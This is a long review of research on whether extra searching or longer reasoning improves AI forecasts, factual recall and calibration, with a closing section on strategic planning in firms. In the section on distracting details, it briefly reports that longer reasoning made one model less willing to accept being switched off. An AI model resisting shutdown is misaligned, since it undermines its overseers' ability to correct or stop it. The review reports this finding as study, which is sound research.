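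Judgment also mattered. With identical summaries and instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and its predecessor, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 0.138. This improvement could reflect better reasoning, but the newer model may also know more about the world. A cleaner comparison changed only the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 when Liptay and colleagues simply asked for a probability and 0.129 when they gave it a structured prompt with forecasting advice. Better-organised thinking about the same evidence therefore improved the score by about half as much as Opus's own research did. The advice made no difference to Opus when it did its own research.

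In some of its worst forecasts, Opus also failed to think through evidence it already had. For example, it gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian university union would declare a national strike of at least seven days, relying heavily on the union president's statement that the next stage would be total. At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet again before deciding. Opus read and paraphrased this but left it out of its final analysis. The union made a deal and no such strike took place. Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus's least successful forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. They judged most of the others to be good forecasts that turned out badly.

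Averaging repeated runs of an agent can reduce noise, but this seems to help little on hard questions. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. Its probabilities for the same question typically had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Averaging very many runs would remove this noise and improve the score on these questions by roughly 0.08², or 0.006. In 45% of the cases, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%, which averaging would not have corrected.

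Averaging different models helps more. On the questions all the agents completed, the mean of two Opus runs, one Gemini run and one GPT-5.4 run scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for Opus alone. Each agent did its own research, so the average pooled their facts and cancelled some of their noise.

### A library of missed facts

FutureSearch's follow-up study, *Forecasting accuracy scales with research*, looked more closely at what agents fail to find. The researchers built a library of about 52,000 separate facts from the written reasoning behind thousands of AI forecasts. A typical entry records that, on a given date, a bill had gone to a committee and no further. The researchers then showed agents relevant facts from the library and asked them to reconsider forecasts they had already made. They used only facts from before each question's cutoff and excluded any taken from the forecast being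 revised.

Both agents improved their Brier scores. Claude Opus 5, which started with the better scores, improved by 0.0022. GPT-5.6 Sol Max improved by 0.0004 with the smallest library and by 0.0166 with the full one, and its gain grew with each increase in library size. The model also did better with facts from the library than in a control condition without information, so a second look at the questions cannot explain the whole gain.

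Most revisions were small. Among the forecasts that changed, the median change was two percentage points. A few facts mattered far more than the rest. In 32 questions the researchers examined in detail, Opus alone found 23.7% of the facts that nearly settled the answer, and GPT-5.6 alone found 7.5%.

FutureSearch also had its agents repeat only their final judgment on the same research, then compared the spread of the forecasts with the spread when the agents repeated the research too. In three such comparisons, the final judgment produced only 22% to 29% of the variance between runs, so two runs of the same agent disagree mostly because they found different information. If that split also held for Opus on the 200 difficult questions, repeating only its final judgment and averaging the results would improve its score by less than 0.002.

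FutureSearch's evidence does not establish its conclusion that search, rather than reasoning, is the bottleneck. Variance between runs measures only how much an agent's forecasts differ from run to run. If every run misreads a union leader's threat in the same way, the mistake adds nothing to the variance but still makes the forecast worse. The research stage also involves a lot of reasoning, because the agent has to decide what to look for and when to stop. FutureSearch says that leading models produce similarly well-calibrated forecasts from the same findings, but the four models in its earlier test scored between 0.141 and 0.163 on identical summaries. The newer models may be more alike.

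Everyone who wrote Bench to the Future 2 works at FutureSearch, which sells access to a forecasting system that leads the company's own rankings. FutureSearch does not disclose how the system works. The company builds research systems around other companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that models need better research more than better reasoning.

But researchers outside the company have found much the same pattern. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events at several dates before each one closed. Search and calculation tools improved the Brier scores of all 12. With tools, the average score fell from 0.670 for the earliest third of the forecasts on each event to 0.606 for the latest third, on a 0-to-2 scale where lower is better. Without tools, the average stayed close to 0.769, hardly better than giving every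 possible outcome the same probability.

Scores for forecasts made with tools improved by an average of 0.071 from one date to the next when a lot of new evidence had appeared, but by only 0.007 when there had been very little. Models that recorded more of the new evidence also tended to improve more (rank correlation 0.74), while the number of searches was more weakly correlated with improvement (0.31). These figures are rough because there were only 12 models, but they suggest that more searches don't help much unless the model identifies what matters in the results.

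The choice of events and dates may exaggerate the benefit of searching. Ye and colleagues kept only events that their news archive covered well, and favoured dates when market prices had moved or there was a lot of news.

They also gave the agents a notebook to carry findings from one date to the next. For the five commercial models, this cut the cost of a forecast by a median of 24%, because the agents no longer had to repeat old research. Of all 12 models, six scored better with the notebook and six scored worse. Much of the computation the agents used without the notebook therefore produced no clear gain in accuracy.

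### More thinking without any searching

If a model cannot search, changing how it thinks seems to do little for its forecasts. Chi and colleagues had six models build a diagram of causes and effects before forecasting, using only knowledge from training. Average accuracy was 56.6% with the diagram and 58.7% without it, with three models doing better and three doing worse. Letting the models search raised the average to 68.8%, but adding the diagram to search lowered it to 64.4%, and all six models did worse. The study tested only one demanding way of thinking, and a model that reasoned freely for the same length of time might have done better.

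In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about December 2024, using 38 prompts and no search. The plainest prompt just asked for a probability. Others told the model to reason step by step, list pros and cons, imagine that its forecast had failed, or start from how often similar events had happened, and one offered it a tip.

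In the main analysis, only two prompts made a statistically reliable difference, and both made forecasts worse. The most helpful prompt asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It improved the Brier score by 0.014 on the 0-to-1 scale, and step-by-step reasoning improved it by 0.011. Neither gain was statistically reliable in that analysis, though the first was in a simpler test.

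In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, added others from published research and AI companies' prompt-writing tools, and included OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. The reasoning models scored 0.216 and 0.217, slightly worse than GPT-4o's 0.208, though the study was not designed to compare models.

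The models may have had too little information for more thinking to help. Their average scores ranged from 0.207 to 0.227, not far from the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. One question asked whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than it had been on 8 December. A model whose training data ended months earlier can recall typical December weather but has almost nothing else to reason from. The structured prompt in Bench to the Future 2 improved Gemini's score by 0.012 when Gemini had a file of relevant research to use. Because that comparison involves a much newer model and different questions, it only weakly suggests that careful thinking helps more when there is more evidence.

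*Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026) offers similar, tentative evidence from numerical forecasting. It tests reasoning strategies on how well they help a model continue series of numbers from eight fields. The strategies helped more when the model received other kinds of information along with the numbers. The most effective way to use extra computation when answering was self-consistency, in which the model works through the problem several times and the researchers combine its answers. Among models with adjustable effort, low to moderate settings often gave the best trade-off.

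Self-consistency resembles asking one person for several guesses, and it has similar limits. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimates how many attempts are useful when a model votes among its own answers and nobody can check them. The number is roughly 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. Suppose a model, asked repeatedly about Nepal's next prime minister, names one politician half the time, another 30% of the time and a third 20% of the time. The formula gives 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 2.6, so the vote should settle after a handful of attempts. After that, more attempts mainly make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

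Repeated attempts can turn up new information if each one includes a search, but even a hundred runs that only reread the same file can't find a fact that isn't in it. FutureSearch gives the example of a fact that any single search run has a 5% chance of finding. Fourteen such runs have a slightly better than even chance of finding it at least once.

### A test of thinking alone

No published experiment seems to have tested a model on questions about future events while varying only its reasoning effort and keeping the evidence fixed. Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting was worse calibrated than Claude Opus 4.5 and produced 26 times as much text.

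The closest experiment tested estimates about the present rather than the future. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) had nine reasoning models estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The main experiment allowed no searches and compared low, medium and high reasoning effort for models that offered those settings. The researchers chose figures that had to be calculated from survey data and did not appear in published sources, so a model had to reason from related information it remembered.

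Overall, accuracy showed no significant trend with effort, but results differed by model. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, and OpenAI's two smaller models also improved at each step. Claude Opus 4.5's median error stayed at about 23% at every level. All the models were far too confident, regardless of effort. Their ranges should have contained the true figure 95% of the time, but no model's ranges contained it more than 44% of the time.

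Missing answers complicate the comparison. At low effort, DeepSeek's model gave no valid estimate for 89% of the questions because it used up its budget before answering. It did better on the few it answered than at high effort on the full set, probably because those few were easier. Hobor and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Marzoev and colleagues, in which changing the reasoning effort of six leading models made little difference to similar estimates.

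These results may not carry over to forecasting. A survey figure already exists, and a model may have seen the data behind it. A forecaster has to judge what the available evidence implies about something that hasn't happened yet, and longer thinking might be either more or less useful for that.

Bench to the Future 2 has most of what researchers would need for a direct test. They could give its fixed summaries to one model whose training data ended before October 2025, turn off all tools, and run the model ten times on each question at each of five effort settings. If the model failed to answer, they would enter a standard forecast, such as the overall frequency of "yes", so that no setting could score better by skipping hard questions.

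Comparing single forecasts with the average of ten runs would show what the extra thinking did. If single forecasts improve with more thinking but the average does not, the thinking only reduces noise, and averaging ten quick forecasts might work as well as making one slow one. If the average also improves, the model is correcting a bias or getting more out of the evidence.

Researchers could also vary the evidence, giving the model only the question, the question with a summary, or the question with a much fuller file. This would show whether longer thinking helps more when the model has more evidence. It would also help to include some questions whose answers follow from known facts, like the discarded one about measles. If more effort did not improve the answers even to those, the effort setting would be a poor measure of useful thinking.

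The test could detect small effects, since Liptay and colleagues report that their questions can reveal a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, less than a fifth of what Opus gained from doing its own research. Running one model on all 1,417 summaries would take 70,850 forecasts. That would cost about $11,000 to $35,000 at the $0.15 to $0.50 per forecast that their searching agents typically cost.

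## When does longer thinking make a prediction or answer worse?

Factual recall is the clearest case of missing information. By the data-processing inequality, a model without a search tool can't reason its way to a fact missing from its training data. Longer reasoning can still make its answer worse by making it more likely to guess.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Zhao and colleagues asked 14 reasoning models factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They told 12 of the models to answer only when sure, and graded each response as right, wrong or declined. Most models gained little from thinking longer. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort and nothing more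 at high effort, although its reasoning more than doubled in length.

Models often gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the small open model gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer, but mainly because it declined more often.

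Whether extra guessing is bad depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In a quiz with no penalty, guessing is always sensible. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. On the hard-to-find facts described earlier, longer reasoning without search did not increase GPT-5 mini's right answers but raised its wrong answers by over 10 percentage points, which lowers the score under any rule that penalises errors. When it could search, a larger budget cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%.

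In one chain of reasoning, gpt-oss-20b became more confident in a guess without gaining any information. It first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then mentioned a CV and a list of fellows that it could not open, and ended up "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. At low effort, the wrong answers it eventually gave on SimpleQA first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning on average. At high effort, they appeared 17% of the way through, so the model had most of a much longer chain left in which to find support for them.

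Some thinking helps recall. GPT-5 answered 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with almost no reasoning and 41% at low effort. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think" repeated many times. This raised accuracy on a similar test from 20.6% to 26.2%, so the extra computation evidently helped the model retrieve stored facts. The benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank. Real reasoning helped more, because recalling related facts can lead to the right one. But when the model invented related facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

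All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered 66% of the questions on its AA-Omniscience test at one setting below maximum effort and 67% at maximum. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 56% at "high" and 57% at "xhigh" in an earlier round. On an index that also penalises wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh". The last step up in effort therefore still adds almost nothing to recall, though these figures don't cover the range between low and high effort.

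Longer thinking does not always increase wrong answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues saw. At higher settings, the model often ran out of tokens before finishing, which makes the comparison less clear. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that a change improved a model's reasoning while making it less reliable on facts.

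### Simple questions with distracting details

Longer thinking can also make answers worse when no information is missing. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks where this happens. In some tests, they asked the model to think more or less. In others, they let it decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with the shortest and longest reasoning.

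In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, for example, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits it has, which is always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to around 85% to 90% with more. It fell to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code. The model tended to try to use everything in the question, and more thinking gave it more chances to do so.

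OpenAI's models were better at ignoring distractions but sometimes answered a famous question instead of the one they were asked. In one puzzle, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more irrelevant text, apparently because the text made the birthday paradox harder to recognise.

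In the task closest to forecasting, models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Claude Opus 4 relied on it when answering without reasoning, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Stress could plausibly affect grades, and a model that thinks for longer has more time to come up with such explanations. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely fixed the problem, because it had lacked evidence about which explanations were true.

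On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longest answers were less accurate than the shortest for all three models that the paper examines in detail. In the longest answers, the models often tried one arrangement after another and doubted sound deductions. Gema and colleagues also asked models how they would feel about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. These are changes in stated attitudes, which have no right answer.

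The largest loss in the study is the least convincing evidence that longer thinking causes errors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five distractions, but only when the researchers compared its own short and long answers, not when they set the amount of thinking. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's losses on the counting tasks are better evidence because they appeared under both methods. None of the models lost accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so the harm depends on the kind of question.

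More recent tests give mixed results. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out physical mechanisms from images. Raising effort from low to high increased the score of a model called Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. On *MemoReason* (2026), which tests reasoning about a supplied text, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on factual material was 90.8% at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five computer tasks at "xhigh" effort that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved. Repeated runs of a similar test suggest that reversals like these happen about as often as expected by chance, so one failure at high effort is weak evidence that the effort caused it.

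### Does longer thinking make models overconfident?

The best-known claim that longer thinking makes predictions worse comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which used the benchmark KalshiBench to test five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The paper concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had an average calibration error of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5.

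That gap is probably far too large. The models were told to give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. A confident and correct "no" would therefore be scored as a very bad forecast. A fairer comparison uses each model's confidence in its own answer. GPT-5.2 was 80.1% confident on average and right 65.3% of the time, while Opus was 73.8% confident and right 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 was still more overconfident, with confidence about 15 points above its accuracy compared with 4.5 for Opus, but the study did not run either model at a lower effort.

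Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed it statements from UN climate reports and asked how much confidence the reports' scientists had placed in each one, from low to very high. With larger budgets, the model increasingly overrated the scientists' confidence. The best model without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right level 48.7% of the time, and with search it reached 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that access to information may matter more than depth of reasoning. But the published reports print the confidence level at the end of each sentence, so the model could have found the answers by searching.

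Other studies have found the opposite. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models' confidence becomes more accurate as they work through a problem. When the researchers removed the passages in which a model considered alternatives or went back on an earlier step, much of the improvement disappeared. This is consistent with the earlier example in which gpt-oss-20b became more confident in its guess of 2005, since it spent its extra time collecting support for that year instead of considering others.

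*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked models to forecast numbers, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, by giving ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 65% of the time at low effort and 73% at high effort, and its ranges also improved on a score that penalises needless width. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved by two or three points, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Models can search a news archive in the benchmark's main setting, so some of this improvement may come from extra reading. When Hobor and colleagues had models estimate survey statistics without search, higher effort widened the ranges overall but did not reliably make them more likely to contain the true figure.

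All the AI models were overconfident to begin with, and extra thinking made some more overconfident and others less so. These results therefore don't support a rule that thinking longer makes models overconfident.

### More material, more confidence

The evidence on people is older and concerns extra information more than extra time. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, read a real patient's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about him. From the first instalment to the last, their average accuracy rose from 26% to 28% and their confidence from 33% to 53%. Blind guessing would have scored 20%, so the file probably contained little of what the judges needed, but they treated knowing more about the man as a better basis for answering.

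Paul Slovic reported a similar result in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predicted races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information that they had picked as most useful. Their accuracy stayed at about 17%. Their confidence was well calibrated with five items, at about 19%, but rose to more than 30% with 40.

Both studies were small, but later experiments support them. Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie (2008) gave people successive batches of statistics about American college football games and found that confidence rose more than accuracy. Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov (2007) asked basketball fans to predict games from each team's record and the half-time score. Fans who also learned the teams' names became more confident but less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics.

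AI models can make the same mistake. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, had four models answer 150 prediction-market questions, first with no news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question opened. The table gives the four models' average accuracy.

| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
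| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Across all six subjects, accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. With only 25 questions per subject, the gains and losses in individual subjects could partly be luck, but the models' explanations show how news can mislead. One model correctly rated it unlikely that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that this was likely. Another was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. It first interpreted MATS correctly as an academic programme, but switched to the Mid-America Trucking Show when that event filled the search results.

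Hobor and colleagues saw a similar result in a preliminary experiment. With web search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error in estimating statistics rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. Because the exact figures were unpublished, a search could mostly return numbers that looked relevant but measured something slightly different.

These results don't contradict the large gains from search in forecasting, where agents could usually follow up on what they found. But the models Karkar and Chopra tested were given only the ten snippets returned by a search for the question's wording, and couldn't check a rumour or an ambiguous name.

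### Following a trend too far

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case in which stronger models make worse forecasts. Their main comparisons vary general capability, not thinking time, but longer reasoning could lead to the same mistake. A common way of scoring forecasts hides this mistake.

Researchers showed nearly 30 models the first 12 weeks of growing measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, and asked for a range of possible case counts in later weeks. In forecasts two weeks ahead, more capable models were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy). In forecasts twenty weeks ahead, when most outbreaks had peaked and declined, they were less accurate (−0.41). The same reversal appeared with simulated epidemics, house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation. It did not appear when the researchers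 replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth that also ended in a crash.

The problem is at the upper end of the forecast range. Suppose two models each estimate a number that cases have a 90% chance of staying below. The first model's estimate is 1,000, the second's is 50,000, and the actual count is 200. The usual penalty for this kind of overestimate is a tenth of the gap, which is 80 for the first model and 4,980 for the second. But if both had given a 30% chance of more than 500 cases, their Brier scores on that yes-or-no question would be identical. In Merrill and colleagues' simulated strategy games, the correlation between score and capability was −0.51 when forecasts were scored over the whole range and +0.50 when the same forecasts were scored at a single threshold.

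Sixteen weeks into the measles forecasts, actual counts exceeded the models' upper figures 79% of the time on average, when the correct rate was 10%. The stronger models made this mistake less often, but they did worse overall because some of their overestimates were enormous. Someone who only needs to know whether cases will pass a particular level might still be better off with the stronger model.

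In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices. It considered the right possibility, that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but gave it almost no weight, so its forecast followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

The researchers reran three strong models on 300 of the measles outbreaks with extended thinking switched on. This comes close to a test of thinking alone, though the outcomes are decades old and may have been in the training data. GPT-5.1's errors fell by roughly 8% to 16% in forecasts 8 and 12 weeks ahead. At 16 weeks, the models' average errors changed by less than 5%, so more thinking neither caused the long-range failure nor fixed it.

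### How to spot the problem

Each of these failures leaves a different trace, and most are easy to check for.

| What goes wrong | What it looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The thinker guesses instead of declining | Fewer "don't know" answers and more wrong ones, but no more right ones | Count right, wrong and declined answers separately |
| A guess turns into a premise | Confidence grows although no new evidence has arrived | Ask for the source of each detail, or start again without the earlier notes |
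| Irrelevant details gain weight | The explanation gets longer and uses everything in the file | Remove a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes |
| A familiar story replaces the actual question | The answer would fit a better-known problem or a different meaning of a name | Restate the question in plain words and compare |
| A trend runs on unchecked | The high estimate is far beyond anything in past cases | Ask how similar growth ended, and score the whole range |

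Starting again is often better than continuing, because a new attempt doesn't build on the first one's guesses. FutureSim's agents, for example, did worse when they continued from their own earlier forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini answer each question 15 times and took the most common response, its rate of wrong answers fell by 8 points, mostly because "I don't know" replaced wrong answers.

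Longer thinking can also appear to make answers worse when it doesn't. In QuantSightBench, ranges contained the true figure about 86% of the time when an agent finished after one round of searching and thinking, but only 65% of the time when it took five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to the agents spending more rounds on harder questions.

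## Does more planning help organisations that face an uncertain future?

Organisations do much of their thinking about the future by planning. A company may spend months studying its market, comparing strategies and setting goals before it commits any money. Researchers have studied how planning relates to later performance for more than 50 years, but they rarely record how many hours the planning took. Instead they measure how formal or thorough it was, or how long a decision took from the first meeting to the final commitment.

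Thoroughness is usually called "comprehensiveness", which Forbes (2007) defines as how extensively a firm's top executives systematically gather and process information from outside the firm when they make strategic decisions. The definition covers both searching for information and reasoning about it, so a firm that rates as thorough may have thought harder than its rivals or may just have talked to more customers.

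### Organisations that plan do somewhat better

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies, and found an average correlation of 0.23 between strategic planning and performance. If both are normally distributed, about 57% of organisations that plan more than the median would perform better than the median, compared with 43% of those that plan less. The relationship was about equally strong in the public and private sectors, and in the United States and elsewhere.

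The correlation between planning and performance varied much more with how researchers measured performance. Most of the studies took their figures for both from the same source, usually a survey of managers. A manager who is proud of the company tends to rate both its planning and its results highly, which produces a correlation even if the planning achieved nothing. The table shows correlations for formal planning in private American organisations, calculated from George and colleagues' regression.

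| Measure of performance | One source for both figures | Several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (reaching goals) | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Financial performance | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Efficiency | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The gap between the columns is statistically reliable, and so is the gap between effectiveness and efficiency. The lower figures for financial performance could be due to chance. The effectiveness figures may also overstate how much planning helps, because an organisation that writes down its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

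Studies that find no benefit may also be harder to publish. George and colleagues ran two statistical tests for this bias, and only one showed signs of it. In *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), a meta-analysis of 39 studies, correcting for the bias cut the average effect from 0.257 to 0.109.

Even a correlation free of these problems would not show that planning caused success. Profitable companies can afford planning departments, and a company in crisis may cancel its strategy meetings to negotiate with the bank. Both would make planning look more useful than it is. But if boards tend to demand a new strategy after a bad year, that would make planning look less useful than it is.

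*Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022), which covers 183 samples, found that planning was more strongly related to performance in organisations facing high uncertainty than in those with more stable surroundings. This may be because planning includes finding out what customers and competitors are doing, which matters more when they keep changing. But the results depended on how researchers had measured planning and performance, so this is weak evidence about the effect of uncertainty.

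### Business plans and the people who write them

New companies have the least to plan from, since they have no sales records and few customers to ask. In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) combined earlier studies of small firms and found that planning helped overall, but helped new firms less than established ones. This would make sense if planning works better with more information. Established firms may also plan more because they have already succeeded and can spare the staff. Brinckmann and colleagues recommend that founders plan and learn at the same time, instead of finishing the plan first.

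Founders who write plans also differ from those who don't. Brinckmann et al. (2015) found that founders with more academic education, and those looking for outside finance, were more likely to plan. Investors usually want to see a plan and try to fund only promising companies. Companies with plans would therefore tend to do better even if nobody looked at the plans again.

Greene and Hopp (2017), in *Are Formal Planners More Likely To Achieve New Venture Viability?*, tried to remove such differences. Using data on 1,088 founders, they estimated how likely each was to write a formal plan, given the founder's background, the type of venture and its surroundings. They then compared planners with non-planners who had been about equally likely to plan. The planners were still more likely to end up with a viable business.

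Matching of this kind can only account for what the researchers recorded. A founder with an unusually good idea, for example, may be more willing to spend a month writing it up. Success can also lead to planning, because a venture that is going well lasts long enough for someone to ask for a plan.

Planning may also help founders forecast their own prospects. According to IESE's *The power of planning for entrepreneurs* (2015), Brian McCann and Govert Vroom analysed a large US survey that followed entrepreneurs over time, and found that planning strengthened their belief in themselves and helped them judge their chances more accurately. A founder who correctly judges that the business is going to fail and gives up early has made good use of the plan, but researchers who measure survival would count the result as a failure.

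### Is it better to be thorough or fast?

In 1984, James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell published a study of 27 firms in forest products, an industry they considered unstable. They gave executives a description of a company with a problem and asked how their own firms would deal with it. The firms with more thorough ways of making decisions had performed worse. Fredrickson also studied 38 paint manufacturers, whose industry he considered stable, and found that the more thorough firms had performed better. One explanation is that the facts in an unstable industry change before a thorough analysis is finished.

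*Inertia And Creeping Rationality In Strategic Decision Processes* offers some evidence against the alternative explanation that poor results made the forest-products firms more cautious. When 45 firms from the two industries answered the same questionnaires again in 1986, their thoroughness had changed only modestly. If firms rarely change how they decide, a bad year is unlikely to explain much of the pattern. A lasting difference between firms, such as size or the quality of management, still could.

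*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) seemed to contradict the forest-products result. Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when market information was often unavailable or out of date. Her team interviewed every top manager and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. The four firms that took six weeks to four months over each decision performed better than the four that took six to 18 months.

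The fast firms also used more information, most of it about the present. Their executives followed orders, cash, stock levels and competitors' moves daily or weekly. The slow firms tracked few such figures. One of them, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months developing a forecast of technical trends.

Forecasts could still help the fast firms. Executives at one of them, Zap, ran a simple computer model of the business every week. When it predicted that they would run short of cash, they began looking for money, and they had a deal within three months. The forecast used current figures and concerned a problem they could act on at once.

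Fast teams considered two to four options at once. Slow teams never considered more than two, and most looked at the second only after the first had failed. Executives at a firm called Presidential spent nine months exploring one product and, when that fell through, another five months finding an alternative. Eisenhardt suggests that comparing options makes each one easier to judge, as it does when buying a car.

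The evidence comes from only eight firms, and Eisenhardt supports her conclusions with the same cases she drew them from. Good managers might make a firm both quick and profitable, even if the speed does nothing to raise profits. A firm that is losing money may also take longer to decide because its executives disagree about whom to blame.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Firms scored high on Fredrickson and Mitchell's measure if they tried to be exhaustive, while Eisenhardt's fast teams looked briefly at several options and then chose. A firm can consult a lot of current information and still stop early.

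Later studies mostly favoured Eisenhardt. William Judge and Alex Miller (1991) studied 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospital care. In all three industries, organisations that considered more options at once decided faster, but faster decisions went with better performance only in biotechnology, the fast-changing industry. Richard Priem, Abdul Rasheed and Andrew Kotulic (1995) surveyed 101 manufacturing firms and found the reverse of the 1984 pattern, with systematic decision-making linked to better performance in changing environments but not clearly linked to performance in stable ones.

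These studies still can't establish cause and effect. *Antecedents and effects of decision comprehensiveness*, based on a survey of 184 top executives, found that perceived uncertainty affected how thorough their organisations were but did not change how strongly thoroughness was related to performance. Executives may therefore study a decision more because the outlook seems uncertain, so thorough and less thorough firms may have faced different problems.

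Researchers also disagree about whether the benefit of thoroughness is real. Samba and colleagues concluded in a meta-analysis that it probably came from researchers' use of subjective measures of success. In *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, Miller and McKee (2021) re-examined the evidence and presented new findings against that conclusion. They also disagree with Samba and colleagues' view that the delay between measuring thoroughness and measuring performance is unimportant. A delay can help rule out reverse causation, because profits in 2020 cannot have affected how a firm made a decision in 2018. If researchers measure both at once, either could have come first.

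The advice to skip analysis in a fast-changing industry has little support beyond the forest-products study. The evidence against spending months on a forecast or a single option is somewhat better, though it comes mainly from a few computer firms in the 1980s.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Randomised trials avoid reverse causation because chance decides who receives the training. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues ran one with 116 Italian start-ups and published it in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. All the founders had ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. Half also learned to work as scientists do, by explaining why their idea should succeed, turning the explanation into hypotheses that could prove false, and testing them rigorously. The others used their own judgement to assess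 the feedback.

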